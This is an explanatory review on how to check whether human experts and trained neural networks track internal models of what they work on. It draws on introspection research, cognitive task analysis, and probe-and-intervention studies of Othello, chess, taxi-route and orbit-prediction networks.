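An experiment like this only works if anaesthetists can say how much blood they think a patient has lost. Wentworth thinks people can usually answer questions about what they track, even though they may track things so habitually that they don't notice doing it. A good question might draw their attention to it, but it might also get a fluent answer from someone who doesn't know.

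### Four pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often make up explanations for their judgements without realising it. In one of their studies, interviewers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons, and when asked whether it might have mattered, almost everyone said no.

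Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by working out what could plausibly make someone prefer a pair of stockings, such as the weave. If so, an outsider who never made the choice should give much the same answer. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. Some versions mentioned that the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had been in a serious car accident or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Some readers also expected to meet her. They measured the real effect of each of the five details by comparing readers who had been given it with readers who had not.

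The readers rated the applicant and then reported how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Outsiders, who had not seen the application, guessed how such details would influence them. The table shows how well the readers' reports correlated with the real effects and with the outsiders' guesses.

| Rating | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
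| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). Each correlation in the table covers only five details, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By this standard, if Operator B says "I opened the valve early because of the leak", that is little evidence of self-knowledge, since anyone who knows about leaking tanks could have suggested the same reason. Researchers could apply the same standard to an AI system's account of its own reasoning.

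Experts have sometimes done better. In earlier studies, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers stated how much weight they gave each cue, and researchers compared these weights with those in a model of each expert's judgements. Almost all the studies found some agreement, though there were serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the experts were remembering what they had been trained to do. They suggest asking a stockbroker what weights a neighbouring stockbroker uses. If the answer predicts the first stockbroker's judgements as well as that stockbroker's own stated weights do, there is no need to assume any special insight.

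### Thinking aloud

Herbert Simon, who had studied chess players' memory, and the psychologist Anders Ericsson defended verbal reports in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can report what they are paying attention to because it is in short-term memory. Thinking aloud only requires them to put it into words. People who think in pictures, as Feynman did, have to translate them first, but this need not change the thinking itself.

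Explaining an action is different, because a person may never have paid attention to the reasons for it and so has to infer them. Many of the questions that Nisbett and Wilson discuss were impossible to answer from memory. A reader who read that the applicant had spilled coffee could not remember how she would have rated the applicant without that detail, because she had never made that comparison.

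The two sides also disagree about an experiment by Norman Maier. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said that the hint had helped. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one, and all of them credited that instead of the swinging cord.

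Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described solving the problem in several steps mentioned the hint. The people who left it out said the solution came to them in one step, so they may have had no intermediate thoughts to report. This explains why people left out the hint better than it explains why people credited the useless one.

Reports can match behaviour very closely when people give them during the task. In a card-sorting experiment by Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell, people stated a rule before placing each card. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 occasions.

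Thinking aloud would be less useful if it changed how people think. A 2011 meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best covered 94 studies that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud slowed people down but had almost no effect on their performance (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked silently, so explaining evidently changed what they were doing.

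These results show that thinking aloud does little harm, but not that it captures everything. Ericsson and Simon accept that people tend to fall silent when a task gets difficult, and that well-practised steps and recognition leave little to report. Even chess grandmasters often leave out the information that leads them straight to a move. So experts may have less to report about a skill as they get better at it. Studies that rely on thinking aloud, including some on weather forecasters, may also make mental simulation look more important than it is, because recognition is harder to put into words.

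### "What" and "why"

Nisbett and Wilson concede that people know what they are attending to, sensing and planning to do. Ericsson and Simon noticed that this nearly matches their own list of what people can report. Both sides therefore give some support to asking experts Wentworth's question, "What are you tracking?" An expert may be able to answer that but have only a plausible theory in reply to "Why did you decide that?" If Operator B is thinking about the leak, B can say "3 litres a minute", and a colleague can check that figure much more easily than B's reasons.

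The timing and wording of the question matter too. A mentor asked "what do you track?" over lunch has to generalise about hundreds of past occasions. Ericsson and Simon warn that people answer general questions by piecing together whatever they happen to recall. It is safer to ask "how big is the leak now?" while the mentor is working. But if the mentor's estimate has become automatic, even this question may lead the mentor to calculate a new estimate instead of reporting the existing one.

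People can also sometimes report accurately why they made a choice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied in nine ways, such as a home's size or a film's plot, and then to report how much weight they had given each feature. The correlation between the reported weights and those the researchers inferred from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. The average prediction for homes among 147 decision scientists was 0.44.

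This study also included the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Other people saw all of a participant's choices and could earn money by correctly working out the weights. They still did worse than the participants, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants evidently knew something that was not visible in their choices.

However, the conditions favoured accurate reporting. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and listed all nine features for them. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, although the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. In the stockings study, nobody had listed position on the table as a feature to consider. Experts may also use cues that nobody has listed, and none of these participants was making an expert judgement.

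The studies may also be about different things. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly report comparing the stockings and settling on one pair, without knowing that its position had made it more attractive. But that hidden influence may be what someone checking an expert needs to know about.

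### What surgeons leave out

Experts may not think to mention things they know. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined how surgeons at the University of Southern California taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it and compared what they said with a list of 46 steps. On average, the experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions.

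The same three surgeons then described 44% of the steps in interviews without help, and 66% after prompting. So they could report a good deal of what they had left out, but they still missed about a third of the steps.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because there were only three teachers and five decisions on the list. The researchers made the list by interviewing three other surgeons using cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what experts notice, judge and decide. A teacher who worked differently from those three would appear to have left something out, but the list could not include anything that all three had failed to mention. Some of the improvement after prompting may also have come from having a second try, since no comparison group tried again without prompts.

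When describing an operation, a surgeon may leave out a step because it has become automatic or because it seems too obvious to mention. Prompting should help more in the second case. Neither case shows that the surgeon is tracking a hidden state, because people can just as easily forget to mention a fixed procedure.

### The nurses' hidden cues

Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. When Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked how, the nurses could not say at first. But when asked about particular incidents, they described a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

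Those reversed signs make it less likely that the nurses were inventing plausible explanations, because someone guessing from general medical knowledge would probably have named the adult signs. Nurses at a different hospital later confirmed the findings, and the researchers used the cues in a training programme.

But nurses at both hospitals could have shared a mistaken belief, and agreement that a cue matters does not show that the first group had used it. Interviews about remembered cases also can't show how often nurses suspected an infection that wasn't there. To find out, researchers would have to record the cues and the nurses' suspicions before the test results came back, then follow every baby.

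The nurses may have found it easier to talk about particular incidents because, as Ericsson and Simon's theory suggests, a specific event gives people something to remember, while a general question invites them to theorise. In the Critical Decision Method, a well-known technique based on such incidents, an interviewer may spend up to two hours on one difficult case, asking what the expert noticed, how they interpreted it and what they did. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, cites research in which people gave the same descriptions of incidents three and five months after their first interview. This consistency is reassuring, but people can also repeat the same mistake.

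### Applied Cognitive Task Analysis

These long interviews require a skilled interviewer. Militello led the development of a simpler set of methods, Applied Cognitive Task Analysis, after the U.S. Navy asked for something its instructors could use. It has four parts:

1. **Task diagram.** The expert breaks the task into three to six steps and identifies the ones that require difficult thinking. This usually takes 20 minutes or less.
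2. **Knowledge audit.** The interviewer asks for examples of particular skills, such as predicting what will happen, noticing that something is wrong, improvising or working around the limits of equipment. For each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and what makes this part of the work difficult.
3. **Simulation interview.** The expert works through a realistic case, on paper or in a simulator. The interviewer then goes back over the main events, asking what the expert thought was happening, which cues mattered, what the expert did and where a beginner might go wrong.
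4. **Cognitive demands table.** The interviewer combines the results from several experts, listing each difficult judgement with the reasons it is hard, common errors, and useful cues and strategies.

Militello explains that interviewers can use the three interviews separately and in any order. In an evaluation, psychology graduate students interviewed firefighters and naval electronic warfare technicians. A six-hour workshop was enough to teach them to collect relevant and accurate information. The experts who rated this information could judge whether it was correct, but not whether the firefighters and technicians relied on it at work.

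Morozova, Martindale and Currie (2017), in *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation*, used the task diagram and knowledge audit with four surgeons in Edinburgh. One surgeon named four things to keep track of throughout the operation: its difficulty, the timing, the patient's characteristics and the quality of the donated liver. The surgeon explained that beginners tend to concentrate on whichever part they are trying to learn and lose track of the rest.

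This comes very close to answering Wentworth's question. But the surgeons sometimes struggled to recall examples, because they had forgotten cases in which their skill had prevented a complication. Interviews about memorable incidents may therefore miss the occasions when tracking was most useful. A simulation interview could have helped, but the researchers left it out because the surgeons had too little time.

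### Models or lists of cues?

An expert can list cues without having an internal model. Operator A, for example, could list the signs of a bad joint and still be unable to work out how the leak, the inflow and the draw together change the level.

The Edinburgh surgeons' table contains parts of such a model. It includes advice to start early to reduce the time the donated liver spends without a blood supply, even before the liver arrives if the surgeons trust its quality and the colleague retrieving it. This advice links an action to its effect and to the conditions that make it sensible. But the table doesn't show how much an hour's delay would harm the liver, or how a surgeon should weigh that harm against the risk of operating on an unstable patient.

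The surgeons may know how the parts of a situation affect one another, but the table has no column for this, although it has one for cues and strategies. Gary Klein and his colleagues, whose research on fire commanders emphasised recognition, also helped to develop these interviews, which helps explain why so many of the questions ask about cues. A list of cues may therefore reflect the interview questions as much as how the expert thinks.

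Asking experts whether they have a model would not help much, because people overrate the models they have. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, flush toilets and locks. The participants rated their understanding lower after writing step-by-step explanations of how the devices work. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker or absent when people rated their knowledge of facts, procedures or film plots, so a general tendency to be overconfident doesn't fully explain it.

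The illusion was strongest for devices with many visible parts. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they could work out by looking at a device for what they already know. An operator at a working control panel could make the same mistake and discover it only when the panel goes blank. Expertise doesn't necessarily protect against this. In a 2016 study by Matthew Fisher and Keil, people overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subjects, apparently because they didn't realise how much they had forgotten.

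"What if" questions are better than "How well do you understand the tank?" because Operator B can get them wrong. But Ericsson and Simon point out that people can't answer a question about an imaginary situation by remembering what they were thinking, because the situation never happened. A correct answer shows that B can build a model of the tank during the interview, but not that B uses one at work.

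## Whether trained neural networks track a model

Researchers can record what happens inside an artificial neural network while it does its task, so they don't have to rely on interviews. The network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called its internal activity, and transforms them layer by layer until the last layer gives an output. Researchers can use a probe to show that information is present in this activity, but to show that the network uses the information, they need an intervention, which changes the activity.

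Most of these experiments use small networks trained from scratch on a single task, so they show what training can produce but don't show what the largest current AI models can do.

### Reading and editing an Othello board

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to continue lists of Othello moves. It received only the names of squares, such as E6, with no board or rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

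The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when trained on a network with random connections, so the probe was not just computing the board from the moves itself.

For the intervention, the researchers picked one square, such as E6 with a white disc on it, and adjusted the network's activity until the probe reported a black disc there. They left the list of moves unchanged. If the network was using this board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6. Judged against the edited board, its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board could never arise in a legal game, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network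 could not have found the right moves for these boards by remembering games, because no legal game contains them.

Simple probes, which only take weighted sums of the network's activity, had failed on this network, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that they work when trained to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. A probe can therefore miss a model if researchers describe the world in the wrong terms.

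Later studies suggest that the result isn't peculiar to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found very similar board features in all of them. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two versions of the game at once. In one pair, which had different rules for flipping discs, a probe trained on one version could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as that version's own probe. In another pair, the rules were the same but the researchers scrambled the names of the squares. The network's two codes for the board looked unrelated until a single rotation brought them into line, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. Random codes reach only 0.68 after the same treatment. The networks had evidently learned something about the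 board itself, not just the names of squares.

### Tracking a state that stays uncertain

The list of moves given to an Othello network determines where every disc is, but operators and doctors usually have to work with probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies networks whose inputs leave this kind of uncertainty.

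Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this cycle forever. Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know where in the cycle the machine is. This position is the hidden state, and the reader's belief is a probability for each of the three positions. After each new digit *x*, the correct (Bayesian) update is:

new belief in *j* = Σᵢ [old belief in *i* × P(*x* and a move to *j*, starting from *i*)] ÷ P(*x*)

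The reader works out how likely each position was to produce the digit, moves every position one step along the cycle, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The table shows what happens if the first two digits are both 1.

| What the machine prints next | Belief at the start | After one 1 | After two 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| The fixed 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| The random digit | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

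A single 1 is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so the reader gives a probability of 2/3 to the random digit coming next. A second 1 in a row must be the random digit, so the reader can be sure that a 0 will follow.

Shai and colleagues trained small networks to predict the next symbol in sequences of this general kind. For one of the processes that generated the sequences, the correct beliefs form a fractal when each is plotted as a point in a triangle. Using a simple probe, they found the same fractal in the network's activity. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong sequence, the pattern collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

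The networks also stored information they didn't need to predict the next symbol. With the 0-1-random machine, the chance that the next digit is 0 is one half both at the start and after a 1 followed by a 0. But after the 1 and 0, the reader can rule out the random position, which helps predict later digits. In a process where many different beliefs give the same next-symbol prediction, the distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the matching patterns of activity, while differences in next-symbol predictions accounted for 31%.

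These results all came from probes, so they showed that the beliefs were present but not that the networks used them. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) added interventions and tested six openly available language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters each. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed. Probes at the best layer accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in the correct beliefs.

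The researchers could not have learned this from predictions alone, because one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically about as accurate as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters, much as Operator A uses only the latest gauge reading. So they replaced the model's belief over the last ten letters with a belief from a different sequence. When they did this in the later layers, the model's predictions shifted to fit the new belief, often nearly as closely as an unaltered model's predictions fit the truth. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

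However, a belief about the hidden state includes the probabilities of the next letter, and the edits may have worked by changing only those. Balcells and colleagues also changed beliefs in ways that did not change the next letter's probabilities. The change carried through to later layers, but they could not establish whether it affected predictions of letters further ahead. They also chose fairly predictable processes, and the smallest model often did no better than a rule that used only the previous letter.

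Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea secretly pushed its activity in one of eight directions, which changed about every 20 words or word fragments. The directions formed a ring, and each change moved to a neighbour. A small network was then trained only on the text. A probe of this network identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up.

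The probe accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs, and for 41% when the network had learned from text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving round the ring. Most of the information the probe could read therefore came from recognising each direction by its effect on the text, and only a little from knowing which direction was likely to come next. A high probe score can come mostly from recognition, even though tracking also requires predicting how the state will change.

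### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search program to test whether the network looks ahead by itself. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

The network has separate activity for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. The effect was unusually large for the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activity on that square alone could cut the probability of the correct first move from, for example, 50% to 13%. The researchers also found a connection that carries information from this square back to the square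 of the first move. Setting a single number in that connection to zero had a comparable effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also read the player's second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

The probe and the interventions agree, which is good evidence that the network sometimes looks ahead. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that should require looking ahead. Many involved sacrificing a piece, and the effects were weaker in those that didn't. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this varies greatly between positions.

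The network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the right answer and the last layer did not. Almost half of these puzzles led to checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were still present, and in 97% of the puzzles the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the correct move higher. But later layers increasingly favour safe play, and the network often replaced a sacrifice with a quiet move. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from safe play, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who judged Leela only by its moves would have concluded that it had not found the right answer.

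### A taxi with a map that gets lost

Other researchers have argued that networks can predict very well with a poor model or none. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, point out that making legal moves is weak evidence that a network has a model of the game. For example, a game might have seven columns and 1,000 rows, and let players drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it stores nothing about the board.

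Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same place, the network should accept the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different places, it should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other. They applied these tests to networks that had learned from turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in the data. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and their activity seemed to show where the taxi was. But the networks did badly on the new tests. When the researchers drew the street map that the predictions implied, it contained impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also failed much more often when the researchers forced them to take detours.

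Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity inside one of these networks, which had learned from random drives, and found an accurate map. They could read 99.6% of the intersections from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they fed in an intersection and a turn, the activity for the correct next intersection grew more than that for any other intersection on 77% of streets, and was among the five largest increases on 93%. They also changed the network's record of the taxi's location to an intersection beside the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test this way, the network's next turn would have completed the journey from there in at least one test.

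A separate part of the network's activity works like a compass that points to the destination. Fixing it to point north sent the taxi north. Without it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi seldom reached distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to the network losing track of the taxi's position on the map. The network represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activity, so their patterns overlap. The signal for the current position weakens when the taxi has made many turns but is still far from its destination, which was rare in training. The pattern for a wrong intersection can then dominate, and the network may choose a turn that doesn't exist at the taxi's actual location. Removing the interference cut the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

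The researchers also re-examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection. The network had the correct location at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test because it did not accept the same continuations after both routes. Its location became incorrect later, while it was processing the continuations.

This convincingly answers the claim that the network had an incoherent map, but it doesn't answer the warning about detours, because the network can fail on them whether its map is bad or it has lost track of where the taxi is. The cause matters to someone trying to fix the network, since a better map would not help it keep track of the taxi.

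### Sums without a method

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) studied how several language models do simple sums. They identified the parts of each model that caused its answers, then examined individual artificial neurons in those parts. Many responded to simple features, such as whether one of the numbers fell within a certain range.

Suppose a language model has to add 47 and 38. One neuron might raise the scores of all answers between 80 and 89, while another responds to numbers ending in 7 and 8 by raising the scores of answers that end in 5. Only 85 is raised by both, so the model gets the right answer without carrying the 1, as children are taught to do. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and found that it explains most of the models' accuracy. According to their project page, removing a few of the heuristics linked to a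 particular sum greatly reduced accuracy.

This looks more like weighing cues than running an internal model. Deng and colleagues, in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, reached a similar conclusion about multiplication. Models first learned easy shortcuts that use few digits, and later added more complicated ones. For example, anyone who knows that 7 × 8 = 56 can tell that 47 × 38 ends in 6 without working out the rest of the answer.

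This is stronger evidence than a failure to find an internal model with a probe, because the interventions changed the answers. But it only concerns sums that a network answers directly. A network that writes out its working or uses a calculator may get the answer in a completely different way.

### Predicting orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also learn a law of gravity. They trained one on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new systems.

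They then used a method called an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it tests what a network tends to learn from a little new data. It has five steps:

1. The researchers decide what the state of the world is. For planets, it consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state.
3. They train a copy of the network on a few examples of each task.
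4. They ask each copy about cases it has not seen.
5. They check whether the copies treat cases with the same state alike and cases with different states differently, and compare them with a learner that receives the true state.

Suppose two gauge logs from the leaking tank look different but both imply a leak of 3 litres a minute, and an invented task labels every leak of that size "red". After only a few examples, a network that has learned about leaks should label both logs red, while one that has learned only about gauge readings may label one red and the other blue. Repeating this with many invented labels shows which differences the network tends to rely on when it learns a new task.

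The orbit network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. In another test, the researchers trained it to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance. Across five sets of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, and one of them was:

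*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁))

When the researchers did the same with a learner that had received the true state, they recovered Newton's law every time.

The task may explain part of the failure. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a network that is given only positions has little chance to learn about the planet's mass. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas also left out distance, which the network could have computed from the positions.

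Vafa and colleagues got a similar result with Othello. A network that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, compared with 0.71 for an untrained network. The trained network was worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). It tended to treat different boards as the same when they allowed the same next moves. The taxi network also had similar patterns for intersections that allowed the same turns.

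These results are consistent with the earlier Othello experiments. Editing a network's internal representation of the board showed that the network uses it to choose legal moves. The inductive bias probe showed that a network doesn't automatically use this representation when it learns something new, such as which half of the board holds more black discs. Networks that scored better on the probe also learned new tasks of this kind better.

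### Tests of larger language models

Zhu suggests that language models may learn about the world because their training text describes so many events, actions and consequences. Outsiders usually can't inspect the internals of the leading commercial models to check, but they can test them with questions about a world whose hidden facts are recorded. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, form alliances and fight.

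Eleven language models read reports from the game and answered three kinds of question. They forecast quantities and events, inferred hidden facts such as which civilisation was most aggressive, and predicted what would happen if someone changed the game, for example by adding money to a treasury. The researchers checked this last kind of prediction by running the game from the same saved point with and without the change.

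The table shows results for four of the models. In the first three columns of figures, 0% is the score of a simple baseline and 100% is the estimated best score for someone who knows the game's current state completely. In the last column, 0 is the score for predicting that a change has no effect, and 1 is perfect. The bottom row shows GPT-5.6 Sol with tools and a manual on how the game works.

| Model | Forecasting quantities | Inferring traits | Direction of effects | Size of effects |
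|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53% | −2% | 17% | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 0% | 25% | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 26% | 35% | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 34% | 30% | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools | 55% | 39% | 63% | +0.13 |

The best forecasters were no better than chance at inferring traits. Most of the eleven models often correctly predicted whether a change would raise or lower a quantity, but all of them estimated the size of the effect less accurately than a prediction of no effect would have. They tended to overestimate effects, even for changes designed to make little or no difference. The manual and tools helped a lot, so at least some of the weakness came from lacking information about how the game works. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at medium reasoning effort and on only a tenth of the questions.

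Li and colleagues also had five models predict how the game would develop before giving a final answer. Depending on the model, 4.7% to 9.5% of predictions beat a simple reference on the final answer but not on the steps leading to it. Models with better intermediate predictions were also better at estimating the effects of changes, although five models are too few to establish a general rule.

To test decisions, the researchers had four models advise another model that was playing the game. Plans advised by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.40 points higher than plans the player had reviewed by itself, and those advised by Claude Opus 5 scored 1.28 points higher. Kimi K3 was the best forecaster of the four, but plans it advised scored 0.66 points lower. The advisers' ranking by these results matched their scores for inferring hidden facts, but not their overall scores for predicting the effects of changes,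 where Kimi K3 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one game, the player had mistaken a conditional chance of losing cities for a certainty. Claude Opus 5 corrected the mistake and advised spending the remaining gold on one well-defended position, which saved two cities. This fits the idea that knowing the hidden state leads to better decisions. But the comparison covers only four advisers and 36 game worlds, and the researchers did not directly test whether better intermediate predictions led to better advice.

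### What would settle the question

If an AI system controlled the leaking tank, researchers would need several measurements to tell whether it tracks the leak, because each of the experiments above leaves a different question unanswered.

They could start by training a probe to estimate the leak from the system's activity. The probe should do much better than the same probe trained on an untrained network's activity, or on the gauge log alone. After the leak changes, its estimate should also move towards the true value about as fast as the evidence allows. A good average score isn't enough, because a probe can score well over long, steady periods and still miss every change.

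Next, they would edit the estimate without changing the gauge log, much as a false report of a bigger leak would mislead Operator B. The system's forecasts and its use of the valve should both change. If only its use of the valve changes, the edit may have changed a stored response rather than a model. The size of each change matters too, because a forecast can move in the right direction and still be far too large, as it was for most of the models in Freeciv.

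The researchers should repeat both measurements in conditions that were rare in training, such as a long period with a blank gauge. If the system makes a mistake, they can check whether its estimate of the leak was wrong, as with the taxi network, or whether it had the right estimate and overrode it, as with Leela. They could also train the system on a new task that depends on the leak, to see whether it uses the existing estimate or learns the task from the gauge readings afresh.

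Without access to the system's activity, they could still ask for its estimate of the leak and test its forecasts. But the answers might come from a different process than the one that controls the valve, as they might in an interview with Operator B. The proof that an outsider can recover a model from a general agent's choices doesn't solve this problem.

The same system may also track a model in one task and not in another. Training strengthens whatever reduces errors on the training task. Legal moves in Othello depend on who owns each disc, so tracking the board reduces a network's errors. A network can continue a planet's path from its regular shape, without representing any forces, and can do short sums with a few overlapping rules. Even within one task, Leela looks ahead much more in some positions than in others.

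Whether a network tracks a model can also change during training. Beckmann and colleagues found that a taxi network learned which turns were legal and the direction of its destination before it could track its exact position. An early test would have shown that it could track its position only roughly.

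## How to check a human expert's judgement

Someone who can't do an expert's job can check the expert's judgement by finding out how the expert learned the job, presenting the same case twice to see whether the answers match, or asking for predictions and seeing whether they come true. Patients need checks like these because most of them couldn't judge an operation by watching it, and nobody can train a probe on a surgeon's brain. None of these checks depends on the expert having an internal model, although some predictions are hard to get right without one.

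### Where the expert learned

Gary Klein spent much of his career documenting the intuition of fire commanders and nurses, while Daniel Kahneman documented the errors of confident professionals. When they compared their evidence, Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular. It offers cues that have a stable relationship with what happens next, or with the results of possible actions.
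2. The expert has had a proper chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

A nurse who suspects that a baby has an infection works in a fairly regular environment and soon sees the blood test result. A trader who picks shares lacks that regularity, because share prices already reflect any public information that could predict them. Without knowing any medicine, an outsider can ask the nurse how many such babies she has seen and how soon she finds out whether she was right.

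The outsider should also ask whether experts could be causing the outcomes they predict. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them, which would have made his record of predictions look excellent.

A good record at one task may not carry over to another task in the same job. In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on many professions and found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups. An auditor may be good at judging whether customers' unpaid bills are recorded correctly and bad at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think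 this unevenness is typical, so the two conditions have to hold for the particular judgement being checked.

They also warn against relying on an expert's confidence. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that people who are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. This is partly because people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is poor. Suppose three neighbours tell a detective the same story, but two of them heard it from the third. Because the accounts match, the detective feels three times as well informed as they should.

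Kahneman and Klein adopted Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, but their conditions also apply to the other views. On any of these views, people could not become skilled if outcomes were random or nobody learned what they were. Operator A can learn that a damp floor means a bad joint only if the two usually go together and someone opens the joint to look. A clinician who weighs cues has to find out what happened to earlier patients to learn which cues matter. Operator B needs gauge readings to correct the leak estimate, and a tank that behaves predictably between readings. Even a fielder with no model of the ball's flight needs to see how running changes the angle.

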